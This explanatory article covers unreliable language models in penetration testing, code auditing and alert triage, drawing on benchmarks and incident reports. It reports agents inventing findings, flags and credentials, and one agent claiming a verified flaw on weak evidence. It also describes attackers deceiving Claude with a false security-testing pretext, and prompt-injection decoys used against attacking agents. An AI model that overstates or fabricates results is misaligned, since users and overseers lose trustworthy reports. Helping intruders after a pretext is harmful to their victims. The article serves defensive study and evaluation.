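# Unreliable language models in offensive and defensive cybersecurity tools

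## What unreliability means in a security tool

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce answers, computer code and commands for other software. In cybersecurity, they now do several jobs that used to need a specialist. A penetration-testing agent is a model with tools such as network scanners. It probes a system for weaknesses, acts on the responses and reports what it found, normally with the owner's permission. Criminals can use the same kind of agent without permission. Other models search source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner never intended. Models also write reports of these flaws for software projects and often draft the repairs. In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, models handle triage, which is the first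 decision on whether to close an incoming alert or pass it on for closer work.

Some security tools built on language models work well. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of models that was run over 14 software projects, including the FreeBSD operating system. The chain produced 644 findings (claims that a particular weakness or attack exists) with evidence from running the code, such as a crash. But an earlier stage had produced 2,933 findings, and a later stage rejected 1,099 of the 2,125 it examined as not a bug or not exploitable. Without that later stage, the user would have received all 2,933, each with a passage of code attached as evidence.

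Security staff have dealt with false alarms for decades. A static analyser, which examines source code without running it, flags a lot of harmless code because its rules are broad. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that the mistakes of language models are harder to dismiss because they imitate the form of careful analysis. Their survey uses "AI slop" to mean security reports, attack programs and patches that read fluently and look well built but rest on invented facts or on inferences that do not connect.

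### Four errors

A model can invent a finding. For example, it may read a function that checks the length of its input before copying it, yet report a memory overflow and describe an attack route through a second function that does not exist. This is hallucination in the strict sense, meaning output stated as fact that neither the model's input nor the world supports. Ding and colleagues list four conditions that must all hold for a typical memory flaw: an attacker can reach the entry point, the attacker's data arrives at the dangerous operation without effective cleaning, the operation can run under realistic conditions, and the buffer is too small for the data. They propose scoring a report by the share of such conditions for which it offers concrete evidence, such as a line of code or an execution trace. The score would expose vague reports but would be less effective against reports that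 cite real lines but describe them incorrectly.

A model can also accept a false premise, treating a false statement in the prompt, a document or a tool's output as true and reasoning from it. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of telling a model that "SHA-256 has been proven reversible". SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Its security depends on nobody being able to recover the data from the fingerprint. A model that accepts the statement may mark every use of SHA-256 in a program as a critical flaw, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

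The third error is misreporting what a tool returned. For example, an agent runs a port scanner, the output shows that a firewall blocked the probe, and the agent records an open service. In other cases, the command fails and the agent reports a result anyway. Ding and colleagues call this tool-use confabulation and class it as known but under-studied in security. It is particularly damaging because readers see that a tool ran and assume the claim was checked. The error can also compound, since the agent plans its next steps as though the scanner had found the service.

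Finally, a model can find a real fault but misjudge its severity. It might rate a flaw as critical when only a logged-in administrator can trigger it, or dismiss a flaw as cosmetic when it exposes the password database. Checking that the fault exists does not reveal this mistake, so people fix faults in the wrong order.

Ding and colleagues sort the field differently, by the kind of document that reaches a human. One branch of their taxonomy covers hallucinated vulnerabilities, including tool-use confabulation. Another covers patches that compile and pass superficial tests but leave the flaw in place or add a new one. The last covers repackaging and report spam, which includes old vulnerabilities rewritten as new, inflated minor issues, and bulk reports. Reports like these have burdened open-source projects such as cURL. The taxonomy has no branch for accepted premises and includes wrong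 severity only as deliberate inflation, so it suits people who receive reports better than people who run the tools. Its evidence is also ageing. Ullah and colleagues (2024), whom the survey cites, gave models harmless code and got vulnerability reports back. Zhang and colleagues (2025) renamed variables without changing what a program did, and the models' verdicts shifted. These studies show what the errors look like but are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 make them.

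### Why models guess

A model that does not know whether a function is vulnerable could say so, but models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

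Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the distribution of language from a large body of text. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues show that, leaving aside correction terms that are small in the cases of interest, a model generates errors at a rate at least twice that at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Models seldom make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Much of what a security report needs is more like a birthday than like spelling. For example, a vulnerability's CVE number,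 which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, can't be worked out from the code, so a model that has seen the number once or never can only produce a number in the right format.

Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but the second part of the explanation is that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect a tenth of a point from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

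Tests of vulnerability detection can carry the same incentive. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known vulnerability, and counted how often the models' reports included it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate, at 63%. It also tended to report several times as many findings as Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 Codex, and one of its reports listed 48. The detection rate does not penalize these extra findings. Some of them may be real, but someone has to check them all.

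Ding and colleagues instead attribute errors to the way a model builds text piece by piece from what is statistically likely, and they conclude that only outside verification can help. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction, and their account allows for a model that abstains when unsure. If Ding and colleagues are right, better training should make errors more persuasive but not much rarer. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models with similar designs could differ greatly in how readily they object or abstain, and they do differ, at least when given false premises.

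### How often models challenge a false premise

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), by researchers from the University of Washington and five other institutions, tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from a set of exam questions. Some prompts, which were written in five languages, asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it in passing while asking for search terms or papers on the subject. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies to these requests, and most objected less often than when asked directly. They also objected less often when the prompt attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

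The 65.3% figure is an average over small open models and languages such as Yoruba, so it is not an estimate for GPT-5.5 in English. The gap between the two kinds of prompt is more useful for security, because an auditing model is typically asked to look for bugs in code where a comment says another module has already cleaned the input, and is almost never asked directly whether that is true. The models also mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of replies to information requests, and a study with 300 participants suggested that such replies can leave a reader's false belief in place.

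*RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark built on requests for recommendations, adds a control by pairing each request that has a faulty premise with an otherwise identical sound one. It tested 11 models on 400 such pairs. The models caught the fault in 49.45% of the faulty requests and wrongly criticised 0.55% of the sound ones, so they were not objecting indiscriminately.

Models differ widely in how often they challenge a nonsensical question. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, published in 2026 by Arena, a platform that compares language models, consists of 100 questions that use real terminology from software, medicine and other fields but make no sense. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so its lead should be treated with some care, but this is unlikely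 to explain such a wide range. More reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that this is because reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they are set. The results suggest that training choices matter a great deal, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. They also mean that a security team cannot assume a rate measured on one model applies to another.

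Telling the model to be careful does not always help either. When Aydin added an instruction to verify claims, six of seven models repeated false statements from the prompt more often. GPT-4.1 nano's rate rose from 56.7% to 78.7%. Most of the seven were small models, and all are now old. The measure was also crude, because it counted false claims that reappeared in the reply and might have included replies that repeated a claim only to deny it.

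### Run-to-run variation

The same model can give different verdicts on the same input. A model normally picks each piece of its output at random, weighted by probability. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes most of this randomness, but *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) notes that rounding and the way servers process requests in groups can still change the result.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters in a code audit. They scanned one fixed version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the model gpt-5-mini, which judged the same 8,115 suspicious places each time. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but together the runs reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 appeared in just one. Nearly all the differences arose because the model changed its verdict, and very few because it left a place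 undecided. The model gave 93.1% of the places the same verdict every time, because most of the 8,115 were plainly harmless. The disagreement fell on the borderline cases, which make up much of the list a user reads.

Repetition helps up to a point. On average, three runs found about three quarters of everything that ten runs found. But Pillow's developers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in that version, and only five of them were in places the model was given to judge, so more runs could not have found the other 16. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

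Average scores hide this instability. In the tests by Neef and colleagues, Qwen 3.5, an open model, found the known vulnerability in 35% of attempts in each of three rounds, but its outcome was the same all three times for only half of the combinations of plugin and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 95% of combinations, partly because it repeatedly missed the same vulnerabilities. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reports the same pattern in tools that scan "skills", the add-on instructions people download for AI agents. Overall scores barely moved between three runs, while two of the scanners often changed their verdicts on individual skills. A single clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the tool's published score suggests.

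### Precision, recall and the base rate

A false positive is a report of a vulnerability or attack that doesn't exist, and a false negative is a real vulnerability or attack that the tool missed or dismissed. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities or attacks that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, so it determines how much of their day analysts spend on false positives. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are real vulnerabilities or attacks.

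Precision depends on the base rate, which is a property of the material under examination and not of the tool. Write r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless items that the tool flags. Out of every N items, b·N are real and the tool flags r·b·N of them. The remaining (1−b)·N are harmless, and it flags f·(1−b)·N of those. Dividing the real flags by all the flags gives

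precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

The formula is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (2000) applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calling the quantity the Bayesian detection rate. He explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who falsely test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is. Because nearly all the activity an intrusion detector examines is harmless, Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its usefulness. The same arithmetic applies when language models triage alerts.

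It also changes how a buyer should read a good benchmark result. Half of the requests in RPCBench contained a false premise, and with 49.45% recall and a false positive rate of 0.55%, 98.9% of the models' objections were justified. If one request in a hundred contained a false premise and both rates stayed the same, only about 48% of the objections would be justified. Tests of vulnerability detection that use equal parts flawed and sound code overstate a tool's precision in the same way, since most of the code in a real project is sound.

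## Penetration testing with an AI agent

Unlike a model that audits source code, which can only argue that a flaw exists, a penetration-testing agent can attack the system and observe the result. This gives it a chance to discard its own false findings before anyone reads them. However, *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, points out that the same agent chooses the probes and decides what the responses prove.

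Researchers mostly test such agents on "capture the flag" challenges, which are deliberately vulnerable systems containing a secret string, the flag, that only a successful attacker should be able to read. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source frameworks on 22 web challenges. A framework is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and a memory of earlier steps. The paper also tested two baselines, the general coding agents Claude Code and Kimi CLI with short prompts. Each system attempted every challenge twice, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 logs from these runs and several follow-up experiments.

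### Errors at each step

An agent begins by scanning the target for facts such as its open ports, software versions and web pages. A mistake at this stage can cause later steps to fail. In one challenge LuaN1ao, one of the stronger frameworks, mistook a Python application for a PHP one. It later correctly determined that it had to combine two flaws, but its attack failed because it was written for the wrong language. A scan can also miss information. The opening script of another framework, CHYing, never searched for hidden directories, so its planner had little information beyond the site's starting address.

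The agent then forms a hypothesis about what is wrong with the target. In one challenge, the target ran version 2.4.50 of the Apache web server, which has a known flaw, CVE-2021-42013, that lets an attacker read files outside the website's folder and, with more work, run commands. In five of the 30 runs on this challenge, the agent found the version number but never followed it up.

The agent next probes the target. In 17 of the 30 runs, it named the right vulnerability and could read files on the server, but never tried to use that access to run commands. Only eight runs captured the flag. Probes also fail because of ordinary technical problems. Restrictions in the test environment prevented VulnBot from installing an attack tool, but it issued the command that needed the tool anyway. The terminal displayed a prompt to install the missing tool, the framework had no way to respond, and the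 run hung.

A target's response can be hard to interpret because it often contains what the agent sent. To test whether a server would execute template code, SickHackShark uploaded a string containing a made-up flag. The server processed the template and returned the text, which showed that the attack worked. The agent mistook its own test string for the real flag and stopped, although it had already done the difficult part.

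Once the agent decides it has succeeded, it writes a report, which can include details that no probe tested. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's script that used a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. The flaw was real, but the script's notes gave it an invented score on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Google's analysts took the score as one of several signs that a model had helped write the script.

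### Invented flags

Peng and colleagues report that eight of the 13 frameworks produced a false flag on at least one challenge. Their breakdown for DeepSeek-V3.2 lists six: CHYing on nine of the 22 challenges, H-Pentest on six, Tinyctfer on five, SickHackShark on four, CyberStrikeAI on three and a framework named sub-agent on one. Two others produced false flags with a different model, which may explain the total of eight.

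Most of these errors came from mistaking a similar-looking string for the flag. The home page of one challenge contained text in base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, which decoded to "{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}". Several frameworks submitted that as the answer. This is only partly hallucination, because the string was there and the agents decoded it correctly, but they had no evidence that it was the secret the challenge was protecting.

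In other cases the error was in the framework, not the model. Many frameworks detect success with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a certain form, here the word "flag" followed by something in curly brackets. Models use the same form when they describe what they are looking for. In one run of sub-agent, the model wrote "flag{...}" as a placeholder, the pattern matched it, and the framework ended the task as solved. The log shows that the model did not consider this the final flag. CHYing's monitoring code picked up a similar placeholder and submitted it automatically.

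Peng and colleagues consider this kind of error avoidable by better design, while misread strings are hard to rule out completely. For instance, a framework could search only the target's responses and ignore any string the agent had sent. These two rules would have prevented the placeholder submissions and SickHackShark's mistake, but they would not have filtered out the base64 text, which came from the target.

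Better models scored higher on the challenges but still submitted false flags. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the framework CTFSOLVER's score from 88 to 106 and XBow-Comp's from 77 to 99, out of a maximum of 130. Each solved run earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty. CTFSOLVER with Opus 4.6 submitted a false flag on the base64 challenge, as did XBow-Comp with GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The study does not report how often the stronger models made this error, so it is unclear how much rarer it became.

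The XBow-Comp framework ends a task whenever the model takes a turn without calling a tool. GPT-5.2 sometimes paused to summarise after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds, which ended the run. In a commercial test, this could produce a report of no vulnerabilities for a system that the agent had barely examined.

### Why retrieved knowledge misleads

Developers often give an agent a knowledge base of attack techniques to make up for what the model does not know. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from the six frameworks that had one and reran the challenges.

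| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |

A typical retrieval system returns the passages whose meaning is closest to the agent's query, which may not apply to the target. The agent tends to treat such passages as hints about the target anyway, which is a form of premise acceptance. In one challenge, the knowledge base returned material on attacking JSON Web Tokens, the signed tokens that many sites use to keep people logged in. The solution lay in a form's parameters, but XBow-Comp spent considerable time on the tokens before it turned to the form.

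Cruiser's knowledge base included examples of common passwords. The agent kept to those patterns when it guessed, and on several challenges it never got past the login page. Without the examples, it found the right username and password through its own attempts.

Incomplete retrieved information can also make an agent abandon a correct idea. One hard challenge required an obscure form of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run. The framework retrieved information about cross-site scripting, but not about that form. After its attempts failed, the model gradually concluded that the site must have some other flaw.

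The scores are uncertain because each framework attempted each challenge only twice. LuaN1ao's seven-point gain came from solving one more easy run and one more hard run, which could easily be luck. It consulted the knowledge base in only half of its runs, and usually only once in each of those. Cruiser's gain is more convincing because it solved seven more runs, and the logs show how the password examples had held it back.

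CTFSOLVER did better with its knowledge base, which it uses differently. It runs its stored attack scripts against every page it discovers, so the target's response shows whether a script applies. One script was for the Apache flaw described above, and CTFSOLVER solved that challenge both times with the script and neither time without it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers have had the same problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and directed it at roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

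The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an attack for it. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. Operators also decided whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, and which data to take.

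The operators got Claude to cooperate by falsely telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which slowed the campaign. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not publish how often Claude made false claims.

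Outside experts doubted the 90% figure for autonomy. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as a hybrid in which the AI coordinated work under human direction. She thought the figure implausible, partly because people had to correct the invented credentials. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details credible but thought the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was worried that the AI had coordinated them largely on its own.

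The two positions may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude. If the operators tested the claimed credentials by hand, Anthropic would not have seen most of that work, and the 80–90% estimate might leave much of it out.

### Attackers' checks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months after that disclosure, covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It does not repeat the warning about fabricated results, but it describes attackers who built checks into their systems. A group of Chinese-speaking operators told its agents to require evidence for each suspected flaw, and tested its attack code on laboratory copies of the security products it was studying. A Russian-speaking criminal had his agents' findings retested for working access before they went into a report.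 A French-speaking hacktivist used some agents to vet findings from other models.

These checks suggest that attackers still expect false results. The inference is weaker for stolen passwords and keys. Criminals had reason to test those long before they used AI, because owners change them and keys expire. Anthropic also notes that humans still review results and choose targets in the operations it saw.

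In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses a Gemini model to decide where to tap on the screen. Its built-in prompt contains rules meant to prevent hallucination. Google also saw APT45, a hacking group it links to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and validate attack code. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are less useful here because they concern scams and covert influence campaigns.

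Autonomy has grown despite the errors. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November it had found one, a framework called exploit_agent, on an exposed server, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. The framework compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and runs it without human involvement. Its operator appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

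Patches are a good starting point for an unreliable model because a security update usually means that the old version had a flaw, so a high share of the agent's hypotheses are correct. Running the attack against an unpatched system then shows fairly clearly whether it works. This may help explain why full automation appeared first with patches. The press accounts do not include the number of exploit_agent's attacks that failed.

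Other attackers use public frameworks. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) lists several that Google saw attackers using or testing, including CyberStrikeAI. That framework produced three false flags when Peng and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2, but attackers may well connect it to a stronger model.

### Are wrong guesses cheap?

Happe and Cito (2025) argue in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* that a limited amount of hallucination does less harm in penetration testing than in other software work. Human testers also guess at what might be wrong with a system and then try it out, so an invented hypothesis can even be useful. The argument depends on each guess being quick and easy to test. One failed request can correct an agent's false suspicion about a login form, whereas an invented function in a finished program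 may stay there until something breaks.

Wrong guesses matter more when an agent must avoid detection. If each wrong probe independently had a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making 100 wrong probes undetected would be about 37% (0.99^100). Happe and Cito warn that repeated runs might trigger detection, and that failed attacks can lock accounts or crash servers. According to Google's November report, as quoted by ETV Bharat, current attack agents "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code.

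How much this matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Intruders who work that fast may accept setting off some alarms, while a spy who wants to stay in a network for months has more to lose from being detected. A company that has commissioned a test may tolerate the alarms, but it will object to a crashed server.

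Agents often waste little effort on wrong ideas. Peng and colleagues spent a little over $2,500 on more than 1,500 runs, or less than $2 per run. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 0% to 50% for one attack agent across its targets, with no clear relation to how long each break-in took. The agent needed 171 minutes for the target with the 50% rate, but only 91 minutes, its fastest time, for one with a 47% rate. The targets differed in difficulty, so these results only weakly support Happe and Cito.

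An agent wastes tool calls when it does not learn from its wrong guesses. In one agent, the sub-agent that carries out attacks returned little information after a failure, so the planner kept proposing nearly the same task. The agent needed 801 tool calls for the only hard run it solved.

The argument is weakest when the agent wrongly concludes that it has succeeded. A probe can refute a false hypothesis, but an agent that thinks it has succeeded stops probing and passes its error to whoever reads the report. A person then has to check the conclusion, and human time costs far more than the model's. More than 15 people spent four months reading the runs, which had cost Peng and colleagues less than $2 each.

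Professional testers describe the same burden in a 2026 survey by Pentest-Tools, which sells penetration-testing software and so has an interest in how buyers see its competitors. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports the results without giving the number of respondents. Nine in ten of those who had used AI to generate findings said that the results needed significant manual validation. Just over six in ten said that this applied to between 5% and 25% of findings, and 27% said that it applied to more than 25%. One respondent spent two days sorting 300 findings from an AI tool and discarded 250 as duplicates, unexploitable flaws, or nonexistent CVE numbers. In this single anecdote, the tool's precision was at most about 17%. Only one in five respondents had a process that could handle 500 or more AI-generated candidates from a single test.

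The respondents also named poor understanding of business rules as the main limitation of AI tools, ahead of limited creativity and limited ability to chain attacks. Their examples included a discount coupon that should work only once per customer and a shop that gave goods away when someone added a negative quantity to the basket. Quick tests are of little help with such flaws because the shop accepts the order and returns a normal page. An agent can recognise the fault only if it knows what the owner intended.

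## Agents facing targets that return false evidence

A failed request corrects an agent's wrong guess only if the target responds truthfully. Almost everything a penetration-testing agent knows about a system comes from the system's responses, and whoever runs the system can change them. For example, a login page might return "invalid password" even though an attack on it worked. An agent that believes the message will probably abandon an attack that works.

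Defenders can plant false information that slows an intruder's agents down or exposes them. Misleading evidence can also spoil a test that the owner has asked for. For example, a supplier who wanted to pass a security assessment could filter out the signs of a successful attack, and the agent might then report a vulnerable product as safe.

### Altered responses in a practice shop

Researchers from Alibaba Cloud and two universities published *ATOBench* in August 2026 to measure how agents cope with false responses. Their target was OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for training. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the shop. The proxy passed on each request unchanged and the shop carried it out, but the proxy could alter the response before the agent saw it. In a matching control run, the proxy returned the real response, so the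 shop was equally vulnerable in both runs and only the evidence differed.

The study tested five models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Each ran inside Claude Code with the same instructions. Each model did 15 pairs of runs for each of three flaws, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs. One flaw let a logged-in customer read another customer's basket. Another put a hash of the user's password inside the login token, where anyone holding the token could read it. The last was database injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a command in the site's database.

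The main measure is "grounded verification". A run achieves it only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw, its final report presented the flaw as confirmed, and the logs support what the report states. The logs were checked for this evidence using fixed rules. Two model judges then assessed each report without being told which runs had altered responses, and a human security expert audited all 450.

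| Flaw | False response | When the proxy sent it | Grounded verification, real responses | Grounded verification, altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's basket | An empty basket belonging to the agent's own account | First two matching requests | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password hash in the login token | A working token without the hash | First matching login | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Database injection | A failed login or an empty list of products | Every matching request | 44.0% | 0% |

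The basket result fell from 34 successful runs in 75 to 30, which could easily be chance. The token result fell from 63 to 44. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.5, which went from 11 successes in 15 to 3, and Qwen3.7-Max, which went from 15 to 8. All five models fell to zero on database injection.

Even with real responses, the agents failed to document the basket and injection flaws in more than half of the runs. To isolate the effect of the false responses, the researchers separately examined the pairs in which the agent had succeeded with real responses and then received an altered one. Agents still succeeded in 13 of 21 such basket pairs and 38 of 48 token pairs, but in none of the 22 injection pairs.

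In every case, the agent could get real evidence by requesting the basket again, logging in a second time, or sending the injection in a different encoding that the proxy did not recognise. Agents that received the false injection responses kept trying, and took a median of 14 more actions than in the control runs, but nine more of their actions were repeats. The agent tried a substantially different kind of attack, moved to another page or made an independent check in only 19 of the 75 runs, and none of those 19 recovered the proof.

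The researchers ran 18 further pairs with Kimi-K2.6 and doubled the time limit to 80 minutes, but the extra time did not help. The agent confirmed an injection flaw in 16 of the runs with real responses and in none of the others. A client who received a report from one of those other runs would have had no confirmed injection flaw to fix, even though the shop had one.

The agents' instructions warned that target content could be "misleading, stale, or intentionally deceptive" and that a target's claim could neither establish nor rule out a flaw. The instructions also told the agents to stop and report if their exploration became repetitive, which may have cut some searches short.

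### One injection run, step by step

In the paired run with real responses, Qwen3.7-Max injected a command through the login form on its ninth request and received a token for the administrator's account. Its 37th request used another injection to extract users' email addresses and password hashes. After 63 requests, it reported the flaw with good evidence.

In the altered run, the agent began with the search form. Its eighth request added a logical condition to a product search. The shop ran the request, but the proxy replaced the results with an empty list. Up to the 20th request, the agent kept changing the quotation marks, the structure of the command and the number of columns it asked for. It treated the empty lists as a sign that its syntax was wrong.

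It went back to the search form at the 33rd request and kept getting empty lists. It tried the login form at the 49th and 53rd requests and both times got the message for a wrong email address or password. The run ended after 85 requests.

The agent then reported a verified injection flaw anyway. Its evidence was the result of a search using the percent sign, a wildcard in many database searches that can match a lot of products even in a secure shop. The shop did have an injection flaw, but the evidence did not show it. A developer who tried to reproduce the finding would have seen an ordinary search feature and might have dismissed the report.

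The same model did better in a run involving shopping baskets. It requested basket 7 and received basket 6, its own. It first reported a critical finding, then recognized the data as its own and raised the possibility of a protection mechanism. It requested a third customer's basket, received the real one, and reported the flaw correctly. The mismatch between request and response gave the agent something to investigate, whereas an empty search result gives no such clue because a secure shop would return the same thing.

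The size of the injection result depends partly on the experiment's design. The proxy repeated the injection falsehood at every matching request but stopped the basket and token falsehoods after one or two. The experiment therefore can't show whether injection evidence is harder to recover or persistent deception is harder to escape. A real defender could repeat any false response indefinitely, so the smaller drops for baskets and tokens may understate the effect. The study also covers only one application, and it capped injection runs at 40 tool calls, so agents allowed more calls might do better.

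### False evidence in ordinary technical work

Agents also accept false evidence in tasks that don't involve attacking anything. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, built 55 test cases from tasks such as choosing which backup to restore. In one, an old note contained the claim that an outdated address for exporting reports still worked and that its replacement had failed, while the current registry listed the replacement as correct. In every case, agents could check the claim against current records.

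Agents followed the false evidence in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%) across 14 combinations of model and framework. The rate was 88.7% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest rate, at 55.3%.

That combination also avoided the false path in all 25 runs of a task that required deciding whether a database migration could go ahead. The researchers found that the agent read a helper script it had downloaded, identified that running it would overwrite the decision it was supposed to make, and checked the current records first.

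Sheng and colleagues describe their cases as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail. They used feedback from each round of runs to write the next cases, which may have made the later ones harder. Their inspection of four open-source frameworks suggests one reason for the high rates. All four can require approval before an agent runs a command or changes a file, but none enforces a check on the evidence behind the action.

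### Decoys as a defence

Defenders deceived human intruders long before language models existed. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use, and a honeytoken is a fake password or key whose use triggers an alarm. Late in 2024, researchers began to adapt these decoys to AI attackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which misleads attacking agents with decoys and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads). *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

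Most of the techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) rely on false information instead. A defender might plant a log entry stating that all known flaws have been fixed, or a set of files that each refer to the next for a password. When the files formed a loop, an agent using GPT-4o began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight. False evidence can thus cause hallucination as well as premise acceptance.

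The researchers first tested individual items on four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the items worked 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. False information counted as working if it ended up in the agent's notes, which is a much weaker result than stopping an attack.

They then ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using the PentestGPT framework with GPT-4o. Without planted items, the agent broke into seven of the machines at least once in three attempts. With ten items planted on each machine, it broke into none. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call this a 100% success rate, but the agent had failed to break into the other four machines even without planted items. The ten items also came from the combinations that had worked best in the earlier tests. The effect is still large, but attackers have long been able to replace GPT-4o with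 newer models.

### Suspicious agents

An attacker can warn an agent about decoys in its instructions. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their decoy techniques to GPT-4o this way, the share of planted items that fooled the agent fell from 84% to 1%, but it also rejected 94% of the genuine information as a trap, which left it almost nothing to attack. The most balanced approach combined several detectors by majority vote, which cut the success of planted items to 14% while rejecting 25% of genuine information. If each item has an independent 14% chance of working, an agent that encounters ten of them has about a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

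In a later result more favorable to attackers, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that agents identified 97% of honeypots when their instructions explained the known signs of such systems, compared with 19% otherwise, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Their honeypots were common open-source programs whose signs are public, whereas a false line in a company's own log file has no standard signature.

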